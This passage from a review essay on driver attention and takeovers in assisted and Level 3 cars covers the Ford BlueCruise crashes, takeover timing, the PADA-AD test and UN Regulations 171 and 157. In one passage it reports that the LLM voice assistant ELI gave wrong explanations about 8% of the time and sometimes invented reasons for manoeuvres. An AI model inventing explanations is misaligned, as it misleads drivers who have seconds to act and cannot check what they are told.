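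That does not show that the newer reminders made matters worse, because the researchers had changed how they recruited and took only people who did a lot of motorway driving for group C. Reagan and colleagues suggest that these drivers relaxed sooner because they spent so much time on roads where the system works well. If so, limiting a system to suitable roads keeps the car away from situations it cannot handle, but it also gives the driver less reason to watch, because the driver sees the system succeed almost every time.

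### Hands-off systems

Hands-off driving further disconnects the driver from the road. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025) cites several studies of hands-off Level 2 driving in which drivers looked around more widely, spent less time looking at the centre of the road and looked less often at places where hazards might appear.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, compared manual driving with hands-off driving as hazards developed, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Most people driving manually acted in anticipation, while those using automation made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and had less time left before a collision. How soon drivers first looked at the hazard did not differ consistently, so the delay seems to arise between seeing the danger and responding to it.

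*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) refers to research suggesting that hands-off systems may be as safe as hands-on ones if a camera follows the driver's gaze. Their safety then depends heavily on how good the gaze monitoring is, and two fatal crashes in early 2024 showed how it can fall short. In both, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise in hands-off mode hit stationary vehicles at night on an American motorway. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

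In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford was travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h) while its driver repeatedly looked at the car's central screen. The driver of the other car died. BlueCruise tracked the Ford driver's eyes with a camera, but even a brief glance at the road restarted its timer, so it never added up the time the driver spent looking away. In Philadelphia, a Ford hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, killing two people. Its driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. The system could not tell whether a driver was watching the road or looking at an object in the same line of sight.

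In the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered. The NTSB blamed overreliance on the automation in both, although alcohol and speed make the Philadelphia case less clear. The crashes also show a gap in IIHS's ratings. The Mach-E's two systems had the best driver monitoring in IIHS's tests, but those tests use one unbroken look away from the road, whereas the San Antonio driver kept looking back briefly. The 80 mph limit that IIHS lists would not have helped, because both cars were travelling more slowly. Restricting BlueCruise to certain roads did not help either, because the system was available in the work zone.

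The NTSB wants monitoring that evaluates the pattern of a driver's glances over a longer period. This would address both what happened in San Antonio and the habits the Tesla drivers picked up, because short lapses would count towards a total. It would also produce more warnings for drivers who check their mirrors and instruments often, as they should, unless designers allow for those glances.

### Eyes on the obstacle, and still a crash

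Better gaze monitoring is based on the assumption that a driver who is looking at a hazard will deal with it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) found that this is often false. All six authors worked at Volvo Cars, which had no obvious reason to want this result.

Researchers ran three experiments on a test track with 106 drivers. In the second and third, 76 people supervised what they believed was a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes, while a hidden driver in the back seat drove it. They followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h and received reminders if they looked away too much. Then the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal either a stationary dummy car or a rubbish bag, about three seconds away. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) were looking at the object when they hit it.

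The crashes happened even though the reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. The experimenters had also told all the drivers that they had to supervise, and 60 drivers had classroom training that gave objects in the lane as an example of something the car might not handle. Yet 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. About three-quarters had not realised that they needed to do anything, or had realised it too late. Pipkorn, who found in the same 76 drivers that a hands-on rule made no difference, reports that some never put their hands on the wheel before the impact.

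Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch. The driver sees the object but wrongly expects the car to avoid it. That expectation is natural after half an hour of faultless driving, and to an observer, a driver waiting for the car to brake seems to be supervising attentively.

The experiment has limits. People on a test track may assume that the experimenters will keep them safe, and a rubbish bag is not very alarming, although the crash rate was similar with the dummy car. Many real cars would also have braked or sounded a collision warning. But the situation is realistic. In both BlueCruise crashes, the vehicle ahead of the Ford swerved around the stationary one moments before impact, and the Ford's automatic braking did not activate. Unlike the participants in the experiment, those drivers were not watching the road.

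Later work supports the finding but does not directly replicate it. Pipkorn's analysis adds detail but no data from new drivers. *Advanced driver assistance*, Mueller's overview of the field for IIHS, cites Victor's study and a 2022 study by Schneider and colleagues as evidence that people who trust a system too much may fail to intervene in a hazard they can see. The 2026 hands-off simulator study also fits, since its drivers looked in time but acted late. A direct replication on the road would be unethical, so evidence of this kind may be the best available.

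Gaze monitoring is still worth having. In a further analysis, summarised by Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues examined where the Volvo drivers had looked during the half-hour before the object appeared. Three patterns were associated with a higher risk of crashing: looking at the road too little, staring too fixedly at its centre, and responding slowly to reminders. Looking too little was the most common, and applied to 70% of those who crashed. Although the drivers who crashed were looking at the object at the end, many had already shown signs of supervising poorly. A monitor that kept a long record could use these signs, perhaps by switching off the automation before a hazard appeared. Fixed staring would be harder to act on, because it would pass a simple gaze rule.

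A car could therefore earn full marks for monitoring and reminders under criteria such as IIHS's and still leave a quarter of its drivers waiting for it to brake. Testing what drivers understand, as Schömig and colleagues do, would not catch the problem either, because drivers in Victor's study crashed despite having been told the rules. A test could catch it by putting ordinary drivers in the car for at least half an hour, staging a hazard that the system ignores, and counting how many respond. Such a test is slow and expensive, which is probably why rating bodies test the car's alerts instead.

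Buyers also form expectations of a car long before they drive it, and attention reminders cannot correct them. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries, two-thirds of whom thought that advertising overstates what driver-assistance systems can do. The brake manufacturer Brembo paid for the survey, which measured opinion rather than behaviour.

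Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the system only assists an active driver, who leads and shares control. Their instructions and reminders were a serious attempt at the second approach, but they were not enough. Cooperative steering might do more, because a driver who is already steering has less reason to wait for the car to act. However, IIHS gives it only 10 of the 160 possible demerits, and the Volvo experiments did not test it. Level 3 cars partly follow the first approach, but they still rely on the driver to take over when asked.

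## Can drivers take back control when the car asks?

A Level 3 driver may read, type or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound with a message on the display. The time budget is the time between the request and the point where the car can no longer drive itself safely.

### Why the hands arrive first

Suppose a driver is answering an email on a motorway when the car detects a barrier across its lane. The driver has to:

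1. notice the request and realise what it means;
2. break off the email and look up;
3. take hold of the wheel and find the pedals;
4. work out what the traffic is doing, including any vehicle coming up from behind;
5. choose between braking and changing lanes, do it, and steady the car.

In *PADA-AD Test*, Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues (2022) condense this into four steps, some of which may overlap: perception, awareness, decision and action.

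Grasping the wheel is a practised movement that needs only one cue. Understanding the traffic takes several glances in different directions, and judging how fast a vehicle is approaching takes longer than seeing that it is there. In one of the simulator experiments that Kim reviews, 101 people were reading, phoning or watching a video when the car asked them to take over. Those who heard a sound began to brake or steer after 1.54 seconds on average, and first looked at the road after 1.57 seconds. We can't tell from averages whether any one driver acted before looking, but drivers typically had almost no time to understand the traffic before they acted.

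A car that treats a hand on the wheel as a completed takeover will therefore give up control too early. The system in Schömig and colleagues' simulator waited until the driver pressed a pedal, pushed a button or turned the wheel by more than two degrees. This rule is stricter, but a startled driver could still meet it without understanding the situation.

### Who starts the handover and who ends up driving

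Researchers need a way to say which handover they are studying. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, offer one from Delft. They define a driving state by who steers, who controls speed and how much the driver monitors the road:

| State | Steering | Speed | Driver watches the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver | Driver | Always |
| 2.1 | Driver | Car | Always |
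| 2.2 | Car | Driver | Always |
| 3 | Car | Car | Always |
| 4 | Car | Car | Some of the time |
| 5 | Car | Car | Never |

Unlike the SAE levels, which define what drivers are supposed to do, the states describe what they actually do. A Level 2 driver who watches the road is in State 3, while one who keeps glancing at a phone is in State 4, even if they drive the same car. The table does not cover steering shared between driver and car, which Lu and colleagues treat separately.

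A transition is a change from one state to another. When control changes hands, they classify the transition by who started it, who drives afterwards and whether it had to happen:

| Started by | Driving afterwards | Optional or mandatory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | Optional | Switches off cruise control on a quiet road |
| Driver | Driver | Mandatory | Notices, without any warning, that the automation is failing |
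| Driver | Car | Optional | Switches on cruise control |
| Driver | Car | Mandatory | Falls ill and hands over |
| Car | Driver | Mandatory | The car reaches a limit and asks the driver to take over |
| Car | Car | Mandatory | Emergency braking when the driver has not reacted |

A planned handover, such as at the end of the stretch of motorway where the system works, belongs in the fifth row, as does a sudden failure that the car detects. A failure that the car does not detect belongs in the second row, because the driver has to spot it, as Victor and colleagues' test-track drivers had to. A Level 3 driver who is reading cannot notice such a failure, so Level 3 safety depends on the car recognising its own limits.

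Lu and colleagues also note that whoever starts a transition is usually ready for it, so the dangerous transitions are those in which the party that starts the transition hands control to the other. Their example is traffic-jam systems that switch off after the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 10 to 30 seconds, which passes the car to a driver who may not be paying attention. IIHS's requirement that a system keep driving until the driver resumes control avoids this.

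The framework does not account for how much time the driver has to take over. It classifies a motorway exit with three minutes' notice the same way as a sensor failure just before a bend. It also classifies only successful transitions, so it leaves out drivers who never respond to the request.

### How long drivers take

Kim cites an estimate that a safe transfer needs at least ten seconds, in which a car at 110 km/h travels about 306 metres. The car can easily give that much notice of a planned handover, because the map shows the end of the road long in advance. For an obstacle, it has to recognise the problem from more than 300 metres away. Schömig and colleagues report that most Level 3 studies assume a time budget of three to seven seconds, or 92 to 214 metres at this speed, so much of the evidence comes from drivers who had less time than the estimated minimum.

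Takeover times vary widely. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) summarises a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues, which found that takeover time depended on the time budget, what the driver had been doing, how the car delivered the request and how urgent the situation was. It also cites a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers who were in no hurry took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels 58 metres in the shorter time and 785 metres in the longer. Eriksson and Stanton wanted researchers to publish the whole spread of times instead of an average, and the slow end matters most to designers.

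Wang and Zhou's own data cover 6,206 takeovers on real roads, though in Level 2 cars. The cars ran or logged data with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, time to collision was shortest, on average, about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

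Some of this is unavoidable, because a closing gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect. But no takeover request had surprised these drivers. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, they had started to act before the system switched off. A Level 3 driver who has just looked up from a film is less prepared and would need a request early enough to make up for that.

### Faster is not always better

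Takeover time can be measured in several ways, such as how long the driver takes to look at the road, touch the wheel, or start braking or steering. Takeover quality covers how close the car then comes to a collision, how hard it brakes and how much it wanders in the lane. A faster takeover can be lower in quality. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) cites several studies in which faster responses went with smaller safety margins, abrupt braking or large sideways movements.

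Kim's review asked whether better interfaces improve takeovers at Levels 3 and 4. It covers 25 studies, all in simulators. Takeovers became significantly faster in 17 results and slower in 3, and did not change significantly in 8. (The review gives the total as 27, although these figures add up to 28.) Requests that drivers could only see were the slowest, and adding a sound was the most reliable improvement. Beyond that, the results diverge:

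| What the designers added | Speed of takeover | Quality or understanding |
|---|---|---|
| A sound to a visual request | Hands on the wheel after 2.3 seconds instead of 6.2 | Better lane keeping |
| More urgent wording and vibration | Faster | More wandering in the lane, and some drivers failed to take over |
| An icon or a light to a request with sound | Slower: 4.9 or 5.3 seconds instead of 4.3 | Not clear |
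| A safe or dangerous path, projected onto the windscreen | No significant change | About half the drivers both steered and braked, whereas 80% only steered without it |
| A view of the road every 30 seconds during a film | Faster | Drivers knew more about the traffic |

A designer who looked only at speed would choose the urgent wording and reject the projected path. The slower takeovers with an icon are harder to judge because, as Kim points out, the extra second could be dangerous in an emergency but could also mean that drivers used it to understand the situation. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by measuring takeover quality, which the studies did in different ways.

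### A car that discusses the manoeuvre

Takeover requests usually give the driver no reason. Vasquez, Negroni and colleagues (2026) tried replacing them with a conversation in *ELI*. ELI is a voice assistant built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. The car proposes a lane change or merge aloud and gives the driver three to five seconds to agree or object. If the driver doesn't object, it goes ahead. This is level 6 on the ten-point scale of computer authority. The driver can also propose manoeuvres, and the system rejects any it classes as unsafe.

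Twenty-eight people drove one simulated route with ELI and another with ordinary requests to take over. On the town route, cars left their lane four times as often with ordinary requests as with ELI. On the other route, which mixed motorway and suburb, there were six collisions with ordinary requests and four with ELI. All four ELI collisions happened after the driver had taken manual control. Two happened during a turn, and in the other two, drivers entering the motorway misjudged the space beside the car.

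These results are more relevant to avoiding takeovers than to improving them. Drivers with ELI took manual control less often, which may be why they left the lane less. When ELI proposed a lane change, drivers let the time window run out 71% of the time, and the car decided. The difference between four collisions and six is too small to mean much. Drivers rated ELI higher on all four questions about understanding and trust, but only the difference for predictability was statistically significant, and it would not remain so after correcting for testing four questions at once.

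The assistant also got about 8% of its spoken explanations wrong (17 of 214), and it sometimes invented a reason, for example that a nearby vehicle was blocking the lane. A driver who has just looked up and has a few seconds to act may not have time to check the explanation.

### Testing every design on the same road

Experiments disagree partly because they put drivers in different situations before the request. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), drivers did a memory exercise for 30 to 60 seconds and then had seven seconds to take over. To make drivers sleepy, the study of smells and sounds used 20 minutes of monotonous driving with no other task. Takeover times for busy and drowsy drivers are not comparable. *When Context Dominates* (2026) likewise attributes takeover performance to a combination of the task's demands, the driver's mental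 resources and the driver's awareness of the situation.

Schömig and colleagues developed the PADA-AD test, named after their four steps, so that researchers and carmakers could compare designs under the same conditions. Each trial takes place on a simulated three-lane motorway:

1. The car drives itself at 100 km/h for about 45 seconds, while the driver searches for the largest circle on a screen low in the centre of the dashboard.
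2. The request sounds. At the same instant, a barrier appears 221 metres ahead, which leaves eight seconds.
3. The driver decides whether to change lanes, in which direction and by how many, and whether to brake first for a vehicle approaching from behind.
4. The driver steers by hand to the end of the two-kilometre section and rates how critical the situation felt.

The scene has 12 versions, which together take about 15 minutes. The driver's lane is clear in four of them, so that drivers don't learn to swerve whenever the alarm sounds. The other vehicles appear only when the car asks the driver to take over, so drivers can't prepare by glancing up early. The researchers record the speed and quality of drivers' responses separately, with measures ranging from the first glance in a mirror to the number of collisions.

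Trials of the test show why both measures are needed. A warning light in the door mirror made takeovers faster when there was traffic behind, but did not improve their quality. When researchers cut the time drivers had to take over from 8 seconds to 5.5, drivers reacted faster and more strongly, possibly before they had grasped the situation. Measuring only reaction time would have made the shorter limit look like an improvement.

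Even when standardised, the test has drivers who expect to be asked to take over. They receive 12 requests in a quarter of an hour, while the owner of a Level 3 car might go days without any. The test allows longer gaps for studies of tired drivers, but the standard course probably shows drivers at their most prepared. Schömig and colleagues intend the test for comparing designs during development and do not propose it for approving finished cars.

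### Keep the driver involved, or let the car stop itself

Designers have two ways of dealing with slow and clumsy takeovers. One is to keep the driver partly involved, so that there is less to catch up on. The interrupted film did this, and so does ELI. Lu and colleagues mention systems that hand control back from time to time to keep the driver aware of the traffic. The drawback is that the driver gets less of the benefit Level 3 is meant to provide. Somebody who has to check the road every 30 seconds cannot do much else, and a car that requires continuous involvement is a Level 2 car, with the same difficulties in keeping people attentive.

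*Adaptive Time Budgets* proposes adjusting the time budget for taking over to suit the circumstances, without intervening with the driver. This would help a slow driver only if the car could detect the problem early enough to give the extra seconds.

The other answer is a car that can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responds, which United Nations rules already require of Level 3 systems. A car travelling at 110 km/h stops in about 93 metres if it brakes firmly, slowing by 5 metres per second every second. That is less than a third of the distance it would cover at that speed while waiting ten seconds for a driver. The car can also start braking while it waits, which gives the driver more time.

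Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, however, because another car may hit the stationary one, as in the BlueCruise crashes. Stopping on the hard shoulder is much safer, but to get there the car may have to change lanes on its own with whatever sensors still work. A car that can do this reliably is close to Level 4. Being able to stop also doesn't help if the car has failed to detect a hazard.

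The car's ability to stop safely on its own should take priority, because it works when the driver is asleep or ill. Keeping the driver informed and involved can then improve the takeovers that do happen.

### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Carmakers have been retreating from Level 3. According to Heise's *Autonomous Driving*, German buyers in early 2026 could get it only in the BMW 7 Series, at up to 60 km/h, and in the Mercedes-Benz S-Class and EQS, at up to 95 km/h. BMW charged €6,000 for the option and left it out of the revised 7 Series, citing limited benefit to customers and weak demand. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, 2026) reports that Mercedes has shelved its system, Drive Pilot. According to S&P Global (2026), Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025, and limited use and regular deactivation had disappointed customers.

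BMW's system deactivated regularly, so drivers often had to take over. These handovers may have hurt sales as well as posing a risk. *BMW's L3 Retreat* (TechInsights, 2026) describes the handover problem in BMW's system as "managed rather than solved".

Mercedes now offers more assistance that leaves the driver in charge. Its hands-free system for German motorways, due at the end of 2026, will work at up to 130 km/h, and the driver must always be ready to take over (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*). A second system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, follows a whole route through city traffic. In *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro*, Hogan found it impressive but notes that the person at the wheel is still legally the driver and must pay attention.

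Other manufacturers are still heading for Level 3:

- General Motors plans to introduce a system that lets drivers look away on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, as Walford (2026) reports.
- Volkswagen has a permit to test Level 3 in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027, according to Lambert (2026).
- BYD is testing at up to 120 km/h, and one of its senior executives has said that sales could begin in 2028, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

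Higher speeds make the system more useful but the handover harder. During a ten-second warning, a car travels 167 metres at the BMW system's 60 km/h, 264 metres at Drive Pilot's 95 km/h and 333 metres at the 120 km/h BYD is testing.

Nobody appears to have published how owners of the BMW and Mercedes systems responded to takeover requests. Wang and Zhou note that L3Pilot, a European project that tested automated cars on public roads, released processed indicators instead of recordings of individual takeovers. They describe the other tests in real cars as small and scripted, so simulators are the main source of evidence on Level 3 takeovers.

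## Do carmakers and regulators use these frameworks?

Research on attention and takeovers reaches drivers only if carmakers build on it or regulators write it into rules. In 2022 the Dutch infrastructure ministry asked SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, whether the authorities that approve new cars should also check how manufacturers design them. To answer this, de Goede, Jansen and van Grondelle (2022) interviewed staff at seven manufacturers (six of cars, one of trucks) in four European countries for *User-centred design for type approval of AD(A)S*. They compared the interview answers with ISO 9241-210, an international standard for human-centred design under which designers should understand their users, involve them throughout, and test and revise designs with them.

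### What carmakers do, and when

All seven manufacturers tested designs with ordinary users as well as experts, in settings ranging from a laptop simulator to open roads. One interviewee mentioned up to nine rounds of testing for an interface. But only one manufacturer had a fairly strict protocol for taking the user into account. The others involved users for some products and relied on in-house experts for the rest.

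The most thorough work happens early, in research departments that serve several brands and have no tight deadlines. One department had 80 people take three drives each in Level 3 and Level 4 prototypes on open roads, a study that took a year to organise. The team developing a particular car then receives a list of requirements and refines the details under time pressure, with what one interviewee called "light tests". The team relies on this handover for what the researchers learned, and one interviewee described a gap in it. Only one interviewee mentioned any feedback from development to research.

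At two manufacturers, engineers had settled the system's logic before the interface designers began. The designers could choose the sound that plays when the steering stops, but not the conditions that make it stop. Kim's carefully designed displays did not eliminate mode errors, which suggests that designers need a say in the logic too.

Interviewees rarely mentioned problems such as mode confusion unless asked. At one manufacturer, a single test driver tested the interface for driver assistance, and nobody turned the human-factors guidelines into measurable criteria. Interviewees also tended to call the driver "the customer". De Goede and colleagues infer that the industry applies human-centred design only part of the time, and more to satisfy customers than to protect them. Their search of car-design magazines and conferences found many trials of concept cars with customers, but none aimed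 at safety.

Satisfaction is a poor substitute, because drivers do not always notice when an interaction is unsafe. The interviewees mentioned no guidelines, but this is weak evidence that their companies used none. There were only seven interviews, all with the researchers' own contacts, and the interviewers did not ask which guidelines the companies used.

### Auditing the design process

An authority can crash-test a car, but it has no comparable test for a guideline such as "prevent underload", because nobody has defined underload or set a limit for it. De Goede and colleagues therefore looked at auditing the manufacturer's design process as well as testing the finished car. They drew on the Dutch Safety Board's 2019 argument that rules should suit the maturity of a technology. Rules can specify the product itself for a mature technology, its performance for a developing one, and the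 manufacturer's development process for one that changes quickly.

The researchers asked the manufacturers about two versions, an audit for each new vehicle and a periodic certificate for the company. All seven criticised the audit for each vehicle. They expected more work, less flexibility and slower innovation, and one interviewee described it as "putting creativity in chains". Others doubted that an auditor could compare so many ways of involving drivers, or feared a "puppet show" staged for the auditors. Two gave the periodic certificate moderate support.

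Their best objection was that nobody had shown the process makes cars safer. De Goede and colleagues concede this, calling the benefit an unsubstantiated assumption. The nearest evidence they cite is a 2020 study by Forster and colleagues, in which drivers reacted faster with an interface that followed human-factors guidelines closely than with one that did not. The study supports the guidelines, but it does not show that auditing a company's process makes the company follow them.

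Experts at RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, thought the audit promising because it would give them more confidence that manufacturers can handle human factors, but they said it would need clear and well-founded criteria. The audit was meant to work around the lack of such criteria, so they would still have to be written. De Goede and colleagues suggest starting anyway and having authorities revise the audit as they learn from each application.

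One interviewee said that when a finished car is tested with drivers, seven out of ten test drives might fail with a random group, yet everyone passed when given an incentive to do well. Whether a car meets a pass mark such as the one Schömig and colleagues propose could therefore depend on how the tester motivates the drivers.

### What UN Regulation 171 demands

The main international rule for Level 2 combines both approaches. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the United Nations body that hosts negotiations on vehicle rules, covers "driver control assistance systems" and took effect in September 2024. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's documents and tests the car on a track and on public roads, and the manufacturer must monitor the system once it is in use. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists 61 parties that apply the regulation on its page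 *UN R171*.

Its most exact requirements concern attention. The car must monitor both the driver's hands and the driver's eyes. If a driver looks away at more than 10 km/h and ignores every warning, the latest permitted times add up like this:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done by then |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asked the driver to look back at the road |
| 8 seconds | Repeated the request more intensely, with sound or vibration |
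| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take control immediately |
| 18 seconds | Started bringing itself to a safe stop |

IIHS's best grade allows 35 seconds before the car starts to slow, so the regulation is stricter on this point. The original version requires a reminder after the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 5 seconds, or 10 if the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road.

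The regulation is looser about drivers who keep glancing back at the road. A manufacturer may count a driver as attentive again after a 200-millisecond look, if that is long enough for the situation. The driver in the San Antonio crash restarted BlueCruise's timer with brief glances like this. The regulation requires manufacturers to address repeated short looks away, but lets them choose the method.

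Other principles from the frameworks appear in the regulation with varying precision:

| Principle | What the regulation requires | What an authority can check |
|---|---|---|
| The driver has final authority | The driver can override the system at any time, with no more than 50 newtons of effort at the wheel | The force |
| The driver stays involved | Warnings on the timetable above | The times |
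| The driver is informed | Signals for the system's status, manoeuvres, limits and faults, which must be "unambiguous" and "timely" | Whether the signals appear; their clarity is a matter of judgement |
| Trust is calibrated | Measures against overreliance, and no misleading descriptions in the manufacturer's materials | Documents and advertising |
| Driver and car understand each other | Messages that encourage the driver to understand the system's state and the driver's own duties | The design of the messages; the rules on driver information set no pass mark for understanding |

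Muslim and Itoh's framework sets no numerical limit like the 50-newton one, but the strongest soft protection in their experiments took about that much force to overcome. A Level 2 system may therefore resist the driver that firmly but no more, so normal assistance cannot include hard protection. Emergency systems come under other regulations.

The regulation largely drops the criterion of mutual understanding. Its drafters acknowledge that monitoring cannot directly detect "cognitive disengagement", and that no authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand the information they are given. The drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiment who watched the object until they hit it would have met every time limit in the first table.

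The drafters would like an additional standard for symbols, messages and ways of overriding the system, so that drivers can switch safely between makes of car. The regulation mostly specifies what a signal must achieve and leaves its form to the manufacturer. Industry seems to prefer this kind of rule. CLEPA, the association of European car-parts suppliers, helped to shape the regulation and welcomed its emphasis on driver engagement.

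### Hands-off driving and manoeuvres the car starts

Amendments have since relaxed the hands-on rule. The first set, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), lets some systems skip the hands-on request and start manoeuvres themselves. This set has been binding since 26 September 2025, according to the United Nations (2025). The original regulation already called for three seconds' notice of such manoeuvres where possible, one second more than the notice that suited drivers in the test-track study of a leaning car.

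Another proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would permit hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. A GlobalAutoRegs summary from May 2026 defines these as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a barrier or other physical separation from oncoming traffic, and no crossings or junctions at road level. The working party sent the proposal for a vote in November 2026.

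A broader second set of amendments was adopted in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) reproduces the debate that preceded it. Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring, but thought allowing more hands-off driving and car-initiated manoeuvres might bring these systems too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The task force's chair answered that each version added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The working party's chair said a regulation should improve safety, and invited delegations to send data.

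The amendments keep the principle that drivers should stay involved, but now rely more on monitoring their eyes to check that they are. Drivers reacted late in the 2026 hands-off simulator study, so better gaze monitoring may not make up for having their hands off the wheel.

The Dutch regulator RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for the Netherlands, and an EU-wide approval needs a vote of the member states. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that one national approval could bring hands-off driving to cities and rural roads across Europe.

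Regulation 171 says that a system must not let the driver set a default margin above the speed limit. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) argues that Tesla's system did so. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the margin from 50% to 10%. The smaller margin is much safer, but it still allows speeds above the limit.

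The vote may take place on 15 December 2026, and the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). France intends to vote in favour (Emirates 24|7, *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level*, 2026).

Anyone with the car can check a speed margin, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the car's driver monitoring. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Tesla asked for the safety file behind its European approval to stay sealed. When such documents are sealed, the public has to trust the auditor, whether the audit covers the product or the design process.

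### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems that drive on motorways while the driver does something else. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h.

When the car reaches a limit, it must signal the driver to take over and make the signal more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the first signal. It slows down with its hazard lights on, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, until it stops or the driver takes control. From 110 km/h, stopping at that rate takes about 117 metres. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre at once.

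This matches the ten-second estimate that Kim cites and gives a number for Muslim and Itoh's time criticality. But the number is the same for every driver, and the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study needed more than twice as long.

To complete a takeover, the driver must hold the wheel and the system must judge them attentive, mainly from the direction of their eyes or head. This partly addresses the problem of drivers taking the wheel before they understand the situation. However, the regulation does not measure whether the driver understands the traffic or how well they drive afterwards, so it drops the criterion of takeover quality.

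Regulation 157 also departs from Billings on the driver's authority. If the driver's input would cause an imminent collision, the car may reduce or suppress its effect. This hard protection is close to the exception Billings allowed for situations defined in advance. It is lawful in a Level 3 car, where the driver may have just looked up from a film, but a Level 2 assistance system must always yield to the driver.

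In June 2026, governments also approved global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

### Ratings that limit the reward for clever automation

Euro NCAP, the European body that awards cars safety stars, has graded motorway assistance since 2020. Testers score how much the car assists, how well it keeps the driver engaged through monitoring and information, and how well it copes with emergencies, each out of 100. Unusually, only the lower of the first two scores counts towards the total, so a car earns no extra points for assistance that outscores its driver engagement.

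In the first round, the Tesla Model 3 scored 87 for assistance, 36 for engagement and 95 for emergencies. Only the engagement and emergency scores counted towards its grade, which was "moderate". IIHS, by contrast, does not rate how well a system steers.

Euro NCAP's engagement score covers driver involvement, calibrated trust and what the manufacturer tells buyers. But trained testers judge the car, so the scheme doesn't measure what ordinary drivers understand or how they change over months of use. The scheme does influence design, and one of SWOV's interviewees named its protocols among the new requirements that can force a team to revise its work.

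### The United States and China

The United States and China do not apply the UN regulations, and in late 2026 neither had a comparable rule in force on driver attention at Level 2. American manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, none of which limits how long a Level 2 driver may look away from the road. NHTSA's advice on interfaces is voluntary. The agency acts mainly after cars are sold, by collecting crash reports, investigating defects and seeking recalls.

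This approach is based on results and considers human-centred criteria only after something goes wrong. It also depends on knowing what went wrong. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports. In September 2026, after a report that 43 Tesla drivers had been filmed asleep, a congressman asked NHTSA whether the company's driver monitoring works.

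China is writing its own mandatory standard for Level 2. Its industry ministry published a draft in September 2025, and Chinese delegates told the UN working party in January 2026 that they were watching Regulation 171 closely as they developed the standard. China is unlikely to copy the regulation, since its delegates objected in May that "highway-like road" does not fit China's classification of roads.

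### Measuring safety, trust, acceptance and comfort together

CERTAIN, a project funded by the European Union, is trying to make the human side of approval measurable. Hentati and Moldovan (2026), in *Integrating Human-Centred Design Approach Into the Safety Assurance of CCAM Systems*, set out its four goals: safety, trustworthiness, acceptance and comfort. Each depends on five things that researchers can measure in drivers:

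| What researchers measure | A candidate measure | Goals it affects directly |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Share of questions about the traffic that the driver answers correctly | Safety |
| Mode awareness | Share of events in which the driver names the wrong mode | Safety |
| Cognitive load | Time with eyes off the road, or heart-rate variability | Safety |
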